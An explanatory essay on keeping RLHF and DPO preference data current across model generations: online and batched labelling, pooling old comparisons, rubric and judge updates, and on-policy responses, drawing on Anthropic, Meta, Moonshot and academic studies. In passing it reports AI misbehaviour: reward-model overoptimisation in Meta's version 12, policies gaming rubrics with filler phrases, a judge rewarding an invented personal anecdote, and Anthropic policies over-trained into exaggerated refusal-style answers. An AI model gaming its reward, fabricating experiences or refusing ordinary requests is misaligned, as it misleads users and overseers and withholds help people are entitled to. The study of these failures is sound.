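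Both figures favour online collection, but each comparison involved only one training run per policy. In the same evaluation, a Reddit policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which shows how much runs can vary. These labellers also had an unusual preference for copied sentences. The researchers read summaries themselves and found that the offline Reddit policy often wrote inaccurate ones, which is some separate support for online collection.

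Online labels made no difference to style, and using 20,000 offline labels instead of 5,000 didn't help either, so the reward model had probably learned enough from the first few thousand. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need little data. Another possible reason is that cheerfulness was itself the goal, and a cheerful sentence is cheerful whichever model writes it. Copying, by contrast, was partly a way to avoid a weak model's factual errors.

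With continuous labelling, a bug in data collection, reward modelling or reinforcement learning could stop the entire system, and the reward model might already have trained on a careless labeller's work by the time the team identified that labeller. The team partly blamed this difficulty with quality control for its failure to notice the labellers' reliance on copying. For future work, it recommended collecting labels in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains and then sampling the next batch from the resulting policy.

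### Sampling from the best policies

Anthropic collected comparisons in batches for an early assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They suspected the cause was a shortage of comparisons between good responses. Policies trained to score highly should produce more such responses, so the team had crowdworkers compare responses from its best policies, retrained the reward model with the new comparisons, and then trained new policies.

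The table shows the three resulting sets of helpfulness comparisons. The last column gives the final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each set. That model was trained on all three sets.

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The initial assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| The initial assistant, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 responses | 52,000 | 70% |
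| Policies trained with RLHF, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues take the falling accuracy as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with all three sets to earlier ones trained without the third. But the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only the first set, while the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three. The team trained a policy against each with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model used all three sets.

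More data or better settings can't explain that result. But only a third of the winning mixture came from RLHF policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much those comparisons contributed or how well they would work alone. The training prompts also differed, because the team took them partly from each set of comparisons. And the crowdworkers probably improved over the project, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, which would have made the later labels better. The experiment supports adding comparisons between better responses, but it doesn't test a change of base model, since nearly all the data came from 52-billion-parameter models.

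RLHF makes a policy's responses more alike, and the team also worried that a batch sampled from one highly trained policy may cover only a narrow range. They therefore deployed several checkpoints at once, from different points in training and different rounds. Crowdworkers' choices between the checkpoints' responses also showed which checkpoints were better.

The data also depended on how conversations continued. When crowdworkers asked for help, they chose the more helpful response and continued from it. When they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, they continued from the *more harmful* response, so the conversation got worse with each turn. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. At one stage many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed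 any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-trained for harmlessness, which a model can achieve by flatly refusing, and advised other developers to continue conversations mostly from the better response. Their weekly batches could not correct the problem directly, because they contained no comparisons from attempts to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat

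Meta ran the process on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. Annotators worked in weekly batches and supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, while the developers trained five successive RLHF versions. After each major update, the developers sampled responses for the next batch from both the new version and the previous one. This made the responses more varied and let the developers use the annotators' choices to check whether the new version was better.

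The developers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. After RLHF, they had to raise it to get the best results from a large group of samples. Even at higher temperatures, the trained model tended to give the same response each time to a factual prompt, though its responses to creative prompts still varied. Mixed pairs may therefore be rare on factual questions, where a preference about hedging matters most. Adding a response from an older checkpoint or a deliberately rewritten one would give annotators different responses to choose between.

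Relying only on the latest model's output caused a different problem. The developers fine-tuned the third version only on high-scoring samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds they included the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say fixed this.

Llama 2-Chat improved over the five versions, and after the third, Meta's reward models rated it above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. But Meta did not report a version trained on the same number of comparisons, all from the first model, so the improvement could have come largely from more data.

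### Taking prompts from current users

Prompts can become outdated as well as responses. In a chat application, a prompt includes the conversation so far, with earlier replies from whichever model was in use at the time. Meta's social chat models went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the team kept drawing new prompts from conversations with the latest version. They removed near-duplicates, limited any one character to 3% of conversations, and made sure at least 10% of the prompts were first turns.

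The team looked for difficult prompts for reinforcement learning by sampling several responses to each prompt and checking which prompts had widely varying reward scores. The same method could help in choosing prompts for annotators, since comparisons between equally good responses add little to a reward model's training. But the method relies on the current reward model. If that model cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, it may give both similar scores, and the method may skip a prompt where a human label would help most.

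Meta tested the value of recent prompts in an experiment with users. The team trained two policies from the same checkpoint, using prompts from the latest model's conversations for one and prompts from earlier versions' conversations for the other. In an A/B test, which assigns users to one policy or the other at random, the policy trained on recent prompts did better on both of Meta's engagement measures:

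- Engagement depth was 10.6% higher. This is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all during the test.
- Engagement breadth was 1.6% higher. This is the average share of periods in the test during which a user was active.

This is good evidence for using recent prompts, although *CharacterFlywheel* gives no margin of error for either figure. The experiment varied only the prompts, and both policies wrote their own responses during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test new comparisons. Recent prompts may have helped because they contained the current model's style, or because they matched what users now wanted to talk about.

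### Updating judges and rubrics during training

Human labelling is slow compared with reinforcement learning, so several recent projects update an automated judge as the policy trains. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this for its Kimi K2 model. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model judges pairs of its own responses on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The model also trains on tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot continually trains the judge on the model's latest attempts at those tasks.

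On checkable questions, this could correct an outdated preference for hedging, because the judge would receive evidence that the policy's confident answers were now usually right. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Its account of the method doesn't compare it with using a fixed judge, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared updated and frozen critics. Their critic writes advice instead of giving a score. An agent attempts a task, the critic diagnoses what went wrong, and the agent tries again. The critic's reward depends on how much the second attempt improves. To see whether mistakes changed during training, the researchers had another model describe the cause of each failure at early, middle and late checkpoints. Training changed the number of mistakes and also their most common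 causes, which shifted in all four environments, most clearly in online shopping and web search.

The researchers then repeated the training with a frozen critic. The table gives the scores of a small agent, Qwen3-4B.

| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
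| Web search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered the score by an average of 8.3 points according to these figures, though the paper reports 9.25. In two environments, the agent with a frozen critic did worse than one with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to staleness, but another explanation is plausible. The critic starts from the same general-purpose model as the agent, so a critic frozen from the beginning would never have learned to give useful advice. Freezing it halfway through training would test staleness more directly.

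Other projects update rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good response. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses say so and get full marks, although one adds irrelevant chemistry. A fixed rubric may also fail to cover tricks that a policy learns during training, such as announcing that "the following advice is the most relevant".

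Their method compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one at every training step. A separate language model looks for differences that the rubric misses and turns them into new criteria. On several benchmarks, this improved results by up to 8% over training with the original human-written rubrics. The researchers motivate the method with a bound on the error in the training update:

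$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update that a complete rubric would produce, and $g_R$ is the update that the existing rubric produces. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Finding a missing criterion and giving it the right weight lowers the bound. But the bound assumes that the existing criteria are correct, and the method only adds to them. If an old rubric rewards a warning that a date may be wrong, that reward remains after the warning stops being useful. The new criteria also come from a language model and add no new human judgement.

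Much of the 2026 work on rubrics concerns a different problem, which is that a fixed rubric becomes too easy. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that more responses satisfy every criterion as a policy improves. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, rewards each response according to how far its score is above or below the average for its prompt, so if eight responses all get full marks, the policy learns nothing from them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) addresses the same loss of information by training the rubric writer alongside the policy. The policy stops learning from a rubric that has become too easy, whereas it learns the wrong thing from an outdated preference for hedging. A prompt in *AMARIS* (2026) separates the two cases by asking a language model whether a rubric needs a "patch" for errors and loopholes or an "upgrade" to a higher standard. The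 hedging criterion would need a patch, because the rubric would still reward hedging if harder criteria were added.

Rubrics can also inherit weaknesses from the model that wrote them. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, notes that a model writing rubrics without access to search can only include criteria based on what it already knows. Its method therefore bases the initial rubrics on search results and revises them during training. *CARE* (2026) compares updating rubrics to collecting fresh human feedback, which it describes as costly and slow. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics can respond only to behaviour that the policy has already shown, and fresh human feedback has the same limitation.

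### Faults that new comparisons carry forward

New comparisons may not correct a fault even after it appears, because a pair gives information about the fault only when one response has it and the other doesn't. If 95% of a model's responses have the fault, only 9.5% of independently sampled pairs will differ in this way. A new batch can therefore correct many of the old model's faults and still miss the new model's most common ones.

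A model can get worse despite regular new data, as Meta's twelfth version did. The team measured progress partly by reward-model win rate, how often the reward model scores the new version's response above the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, engagement breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

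*CharacterFlywheel* attributes the failure to overoptimisation. Recent comparisons could not prevent it, because they covered the policy as it was before that round of training.

The spike in emoji use seen in version 12 began in version 11, one of the most successful releases, which raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the decline. Recent prompts could have spread the habit, because the policy tends to copy emojis from earlier turns, and prompts drawn from conversations with version 11 would have given version 12 more of them to copy. Meta did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a habit can grow from round to round without any annotator preferring it.

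After version 12, the team began aiming for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with a maximum of 65%, and treating a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again, though the new annotation guidelines and data mix may also have contributed. The figures come from a few releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

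These results measure engagement, which can differ from quality because people may use a chatbot more when it is entertaining or flattering. Meta found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies tended to contain thanks and good wishes, and it decided not to train directly on predictions of such reactions. New features also increased use, and image generation added 1.7% to engagement breadth in version 9. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 70B. Because the A/B tests measured use, the drop for version 12 doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were less accurate or helpful.

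### Deciding when to stop

The win-rate limit helps developers decide when to end one round of policy training. Deciding whether to pay for another round is harder because the gain from each one can be small. Before launch, human judges preferred each new version of Meta's chat model to the previous one 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6–57.6%. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points, so the gain from a typical round would have been hard to distinguish from no progress.

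The small gains still added up. Judges preferred version 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o 37.4% of the time, and they preferred version 7 to it 46.2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four rounds would produce that increase if each version beat the last about 52% of the time. Developers who compared only the latest two versions might have stopped too early. Comparing every version with the same outside model makes slow progress easier to see.

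The fresh-batch test can also show whether new labels still improve the reward model. If retraining hardly improves accuracy over several batches, and human ratings against the outside model have levelled off, more comparisons of the same kind are probably not worth the cost. A new base model, new types of prompt or a new habit in the responses would be a reason to start collecting again.

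## Deciding what to do with the old comparisons

Once developers have a new batch of comparisons, they can train the next reward model on that batch alone or pool it with every earlier batch. A compromise that takes less compute than pooling everything is to draw a fixed number of pairs from all the batches, so that the training set stays the same size. Developers can also train a separate reward model on each batch and combine the models.

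The usual choice is to pool the old comparisons with the new ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes an iterated RLHF procedure that adds each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones and uses the whole collection for the next update.

### Four rounds of simulated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues compared these options in simulations small enough to repeat many times. The policy had 410 million parameters and learned to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating RLHF. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of people. Each run had four rounds, and the researchers repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Every 300 training steps, they used the gold model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

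Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, and its lead was clearest when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. The fixed-size sample came second, slightly ahead of the latest batch alone. All three did much better than a single round of RLHF. Beyond about 200 nats, the single-round policy's gold score collapsed to below zero, while the fourth-round policies kept positive scores.

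Pooling probably works better mostly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pool contained four batches. The fixed-size sample also included old comparisons, but it was smaller than the pool and did little better than the latest batch alone. Wolf and colleagues give the same explanation, citing earlier evidence that more training data makes a reward model harder to overoptimise.

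Reward models trained on only the latest batch did better on one measure, which was how closely the distribution of their scores matched that of the gold model's. The two distributions stayed close throughout the fourth round, whereas with pooled data they grew closer at first and then moved apart again as the policy moved far from its starting point. The reward models trained on pooled data still produced better policies.

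Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data from those rounds. The researchers tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their weights, and training the policy on the lowest score any model gave. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round, but both methods require running every reward model throughout policy training.

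The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model was safest. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of the two models' weights improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that each round has to relearn what the previous policy had learned. Even with the best combination, gains levelled off after three rounds.

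### A base model that never improved

These simulations test a remedy for overoptimisation more than one for stale data. Every policy started from the same small base model, and only RLHF made it more capable. In the hedging example, by contrast, confident answers used to be mostly wrong, and a new base model makes them reliable. The gold model also applied one fixed standard of quality, so the simulations don't cover changes in annotation guidelines or in what users want.

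Some attributes may still have become more or less desirable as the policies trained. Longer answers, for example, could have been better in the first round but worse once a policy had learned to pad everything. If such conflicts had been common, pooling should have done badly, especially with reward models too small to learn a separate preference for each round. Pooling did better, so preferences about most attributes were probably consistent across rounds. That is expected with successive versions of one model, but it is little evidence about what happens when a strong base model replaces a weak one.

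Anthropic's equal-sized experiment also leaves open whether keeping the old comparisons helps. Bai and colleagues tested a mixture of old and new comparisons against old ones alone, so their result shows only the value of adding new data.

### Why old comparisons can still be useful

Old pairs contain mistakes that the current policy rarely makes. Suppose an early model often wrote garbled sentences, and labellers rejected them. The current model hardly ever writes them, so a new batch has almost no pairs that would teach a reward model to penalise garbled text. Reinforcement learning can push the policy back towards such text, and a reward model trained only on the new batch might not penalise it.

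Something similar may explain the loss of rhyming skill in *Llama 2*, which Meta's developers fixed by bringing back samples from earlier versions. The policy was trained to imitate these samples rather than compare them, but a reward model could lose an ability in the same way if the latest batch of comparisons contained no examples of it.

Meta's developers also kept comparisons that did not involve Llama 2-Chat. They had started with public datasets because their own annotators were still at work. They saw no negative transfer from this data, meaning it did not make the reward model worse. They therefore kept it in the mixture, hoping it would help the reward model generalise and leave the policy fewer weaknesses to exploit.

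The safety reward model was trained on 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons, and the developers found the helpfulness data especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Choosing between two safe responses presumably depends on which is more helpful, and safety comparisons alone may not teach that well.

The public datasets are only a partial test of stale data. More than two-thirds of their roughly 1.5 million comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people write the responses, so those comparisons could not encode the weaknesses of an earlier Llama model. Meta's later social chat models, described in *CharacterFlywheel*, provide a closer test. Their reward models maintained steady accuracy on old batches while training on each new one.

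*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, so that the data would resemble the current policy's responses. This division makes sense because a reward model may have to score anything the policy produces during training, including old mistakes, whereas DPO uses only the responses in the dataset.

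### When old pairs outnumber new ones

Pooling the old and new comparisons can fail when labellers' preference about an attribute has reversed. Suppose the developers in the hedging example have 10,000 old mixed pairs, each with one confident and one hedged response from the weak model, and collect 2,000 new mixed pairs from the strong model. Labellers preferred the confident response in 35% of the old pairs (3,500) and 65% of the new ones (1,300). Across all 12,000 pairs, labellers preferred the confident response in 4,800, or 40%.

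A reward model that detects only confidence will therefore still penalise it. The table shows how training with β = 0.5 changes the strong model. Before this training, 75% of its answers are acceptable.

| Mixed pairs used for the reward model | Confident response preferred | Score for confidence | Acceptable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 old | 35% | −0.62 | 67% |
| 10,000 old and 2,000 new | 40% | −0.41 | 69% |
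| 2,000 old and 2,000 new | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 old and 50,000 new | 60% | +0.41 | 81% |
| 2,000 new | 65% | +0.62 | 83% |

Training on the pooled data makes the strong model worse. Training on a fixed-size mix with equal numbers of old and new pairs neither helps nor harms it. If the developers keep pooling and add 2,000 new mixed pairs per round, they need five rounds just to bring the penalty to zero.

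In general, write $n$ for the number of mixed pairs and $p$ for the share in which labellers prefer the confident response. The pool favours confidence only if

$$n_{\text{new}}\big(p_{\text{new}} - \tfrac12\big) \;>\; n_{\text{old}}\big(\tfrac12 - p_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here the old and new shares are equally far from 50%, so the sign changes once new pairs outnumber old ones. If labellers preferred the strong model's confident responses only 55% of the time, the developers would need more than 30,000 new pairs to outweigh the 10,000 old ones.

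Another option is to keep every pair but count each new one more than five times, which also reverses the sign. Importance weighting is a finer version of this idea.

The pooled result follows from a general theorem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) considers labels that depend on "hidden context", which is information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. It proves that Bradley–Terry training then combines the conflicting labels according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average support against the others. In the hedging example, the hidden context is which model wrote the pair, and the old pairs have five times as many votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the same ranking for unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, so making the reward model more flexible does not help if it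 still lacks the context.

Giving the reward model the earlier estimate of correctness, which is right 80% of the time, does not restore the right sign either. In the pooled pairs, labellers prefer the confident response 43.5% of the time, whether the estimate marks both responses as correct or neither. In the new pairs alone, they prefer it 56% of the time when both are marked correct and 71% when neither is.

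Removing unclear labels can strengthen an outdated preference. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the responses, which reduces noise. But if the developers in the example used a similar filter and dropped every pair in which both responses were correct or both were wrong, the share favouring confidence would fall from 40% to 31%.

### When a reward model can tell the generations apart

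Pooling is much safer if the text of a response reveals which model wrote it. The reward model can then learn to penalise confidence in responses that resemble the weak model's and reward it in responses that resemble the strong model's.

Bai and colleagues found evidence that reward models can handle conflicting preferences in this way. They trained models on 42,000 comparisons in total, varying the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of preferences conflicted. Larger models still learned both from a wide range of mixtures. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first classify the data and then score it accordingly.

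Larger models were also less sensitive to the balance of the data. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. In these experiments, however, the prompt usually shows which preference applies, because a request for help looks different from an attempt to provoke harm. Old and new models may answer identical prompts, and then only the response can show which model wrote it.

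A response often contains enough information to identify the model that wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to do this and reached 97.1% accuracy across five leading chat models, where guessing would give 20%. Much of the information was in word choice. For four smaller chat models, accuracy stayed above 90% when the prompts restricted the length or formatting of the responses.

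These figures allow a rough estimate of when pooling would be safe. Suppose a reward model identifies a pair's generation with accuracy $a$, for both old and new pairs. The pairs it classifies as new will then include $2{,}000a$ new pairs and $10{,}000(1-a)$ old ones. It learns the right sign for these pairs only if the new ones outnumber the old, which requires $a$ to be above 83%. The table applies this calculation to some of the accuracies that Sun and colleagues measured.

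| Models to tell apart | Classifier's accuracy | Confident response preferred in pairs treated as new |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama model with two sampling methods | 50.0% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 63.1% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 77.0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 85.5% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | 64% |

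On these numbers, pooling would be fairly safe after a switch to a different model family. A switch to a larger model in the same family would be near or below the threshold, even though the larger model may know much more.

A reward model will probably recognise generations less reliably than these classifiers. Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on 10,000 responses per model, labelled by source. A reward model gets no such labels, so it learns to recognise the source only as far as that helps it predict preferences. Sun and colleagues also found that models trained on another model's output inherit many of its habits, so fine-tuning a new model on the old one's responses would make the two harder to tell apart.

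Even if the reward model can perfectly distinguish old responses from new ones, the labels don't establish how the two styles compare when both responses in every pair come from the same model. They establish only that hedging is better in the old style and confidence is better in the new one. The reward model might happen to score the old style higher, and the policy could earn that score by drifting back towards old, hedged answers. Adding some pairs with one response from each model would supply the missing comparison. Such pairs worked well for DPO in *AIR* (2025), where matching one of the policy's own responses with those of other models beat using only other models' responses by 1.38 points and using only the policy's own by 2.56.

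### Choosing by attribute and task

Pooling old and new comparisons is a sensible default between rounds on the same base model. A change of base model is a good time to audit the old comparisons, because some of what a model learns from them may be outdated while the rest is still sound. The right choice for each attribute the audit flags depends on how its link to the labels has changed.

| Change from old pairs to new ones | What to do with the old pairs |
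|---|---|
| Little or no change, as one would expect for garbled text | Pool them all |
| The preference weakens but keeps its direction, as with copying (58.0% to 52.7%) | Pool them, or use a fixed-size mix with more of the new pairs |
| The preference reverses, as in the hedging example | Leave out the old pairs that differ in this attribute, and keep the others |

In the hedging example, the developers can leave out the old mixed pairs and still have 2,000 new ones, enough to measure the preference for confidence to within about two percentage points. They can keep any old pairs in which both responses are confident or both are hedged, because those pairs still help a reward model tell right answers from wrong ones and cannot directly teach it to prefer hedging.

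The type of task affects how much checking the old data needs. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared DPO on the policy's own responses with DPO on other models' responses. Using the policy's own responses helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. The early OpenAI experiments on story style, which used a reward model rather than DPO, also found no benefit from fresh labels. Old comparisons about tone or storytelling can therefore usually stay in the pool. Comparisons about facts or mathematics need more checking, since a more capable model changes which answers are likely to be correct.

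If the audit is inconclusive, developers can train one reward model on the pool and another on the latest batch, then test both on held-out new pairs. The pooled model may have higher overall accuracy simply because it trained on more data. But if it scores below 50% on the pairs that the confident response won, it has probably kept the old preference, and developers can remove the old mixed pairs and retrain it.

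## Choosing whose responses to train on when there is no separate reward model

When developers use a reward model, old responses influence the policy only through that model's scores. DPO trains the policy directly towards or away from the responses. The abilities of the model that generated them also determine which attributes correlate with the preference labels.

### What DPO learns from a pair

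Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The formula has no term for quality, so DPO favours anything that is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. For example, suppose 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list, and lists have nothing to do with quality. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of a list by (0.8/0.2)/(0.3/0.7), or 9.3. A policy that used lists half the time would end up using them 90% of the time, more often than the chosen responses do. With β = 0.5, it would use them 99% of the time.

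The formula also shows why old pairs may do little about a new model's mistakes. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no direct signal to make a good response more likely, or a bad one less likely, if that response never appears in the data. If the old model often made arithmetic errors and the new one tends to misquote sources, the old pairs will mostly lower the probability of arithmetic errors that the new model rarely makes. All responses share the network's parameters, so training on these pairs will also affect how often the new model misquotes sources, but it could make misquotation either more or less frequent.

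*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how typical a response is of a given policy. For each token (a word or part of one), it divides the probability the policy gives that token by the average probability of a token the policy would sample at that point. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the response. A policy's own responses usually score above 0.9. Responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, scored 0.60 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.54 for Gemma-2-9B-it. These gaps compound over hundreds of tokens, so the smaller models would almost never write such responses in full.

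### Claims the policy cannot support

Chosen responses from a much stronger model may contain names and dates that the policy never learned. Training on these responses can teach the policy to produce specific claims without giving it the knowledge to get them right.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether a model becomes more accurate when facts it doesn't know are removed from its supervised fine-tuning data. They split 3,468 crowdsourced answers into separate claims, asked the base model Qwen3-4B five questions about each factual claim, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They then trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the edited ones. When the copies wrote biographies, evidence from Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the first copy's claims and 56.2% of the second's. Much of this improvement came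 from saying less about obscure people. The second copy refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made 2,561 supported claims in total, compared with 5,061.

The risk for DPO depends on the rejected responses. If they contain as many unfamiliar claims as the chosen ones, the labels don't train the policy to make more such claims. The risk is greater if the policy itself generates the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating the rejected ones, DPO with a small β is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. In their experiments, the two methods performed similarly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares responses to 805 prompts with a reference model's. DPO won 37.6% of comparisons and fine-tuning won 35.8%. These win rates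 and the AlpacaEval figures below are adjusted for length.

An automatic judge can make the problem worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for an event in which "you" made a positive impact on someone's life. The policy's own response, that a language model has no personal experiences, received a reward score of 0.08, while Qwen's invented story about tutoring a girl named Maria received 0.23. A preference pair built from these scores would teach the policy to invent personal experiences.

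### Own responses help some policies more than others

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares training on a policy's own responses with training on those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. The same preference model labelled both sets, so different labelling standards could not explain any difference in results. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting point for Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B with only supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model.

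| Policy before this round of DPO | Before | After DPO on UltraFeedback responses | After DPO on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr, after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. At first, a policy rarely writes a good response, so it learns most from a varied set of responses by other models. Once it can write good responses, it learns more from high-quality pairs, which it can increasingly supply itself. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the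 Llama responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on UltraFeedback.

The reversal is consistent with this explanation, but variety may not be the only cause. Both responses in a Llama pair came from the same model, so they may also have been closer in quality than the two in an UltraFeedback pair.

The method for telling the stages apart takes two of the policy's own responses and two from the other dataset for each prompt, and a preference model judges all four cross-comparisons. If the policy's own responses win more than half of the comparisons overall, the method selects them for training. They won 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Across five models and three starting points for each, the selected data gave the better result in 14 of 15 cases. Some of these successes are weak evidence, because the weakest models won only 1–6% of comparisons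 and several differences were below one point. With 805 prompts, the standard error near a 5% win rate is about 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied both responses in each off-policy pair. Qwen's pairs clearly beat the policy's own for a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B, but Gemma-2-9B-it did better with its own pairs (68.4% against 65.8%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct also did better with its own pairs, but by a smaller margin (48.1% against 46.9%), and the two sources were nearly equal on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. The two studies are not fully independent, since both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and close relatives of the same Mistral model.

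Wang and colleagues raised the win rates further, to 71.9% for Gemma and 50.6% for Llama, by having Qwen write only the first four or eight tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. This seems to work because a good opening improves the response while the rest stays typical of the policy. The opening can also introduce Qwen's faults. In the example above, the opening "A few years ago" led the policy to generate its own made-up tutoring story.

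### Task type and mixing

An average over many tasks can hide opposite effects. *SIMPLEMIX* found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses gave almost the same overall AlpacaEval win rate (27.3%) as training it on UltraFeedback's (27.9%). Training on its own responses was better by 5.7 points for mathematics and 7.0 for coding, but worse by 2.9 for creative writing and 3.3 for personal recommendations. Each category contains only some of the 805 prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate would be about 4.5 points, so the pattern is plausible but the individual figures are rough.

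With the number of pairs held fixed, taking half from UltraFeedback and half from the policy's own responses beat using either source alone. The gain over the average of the two single-source results was about 6 points for Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has had only supervised fine-tuning, and 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's abstract reports 6.03, which matches the Tülu results alone. Making the policy's responses more varied, by sampling at higher temperatures or prompting for different answers, lowered their quality and the final results. Keeping only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and adding an equal number of the policy's own improved the mixture further.

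A small share of the policy's own responses may be enough. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs that included rejected responses from the policy, and the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poorer, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% of the data brought no further gain.

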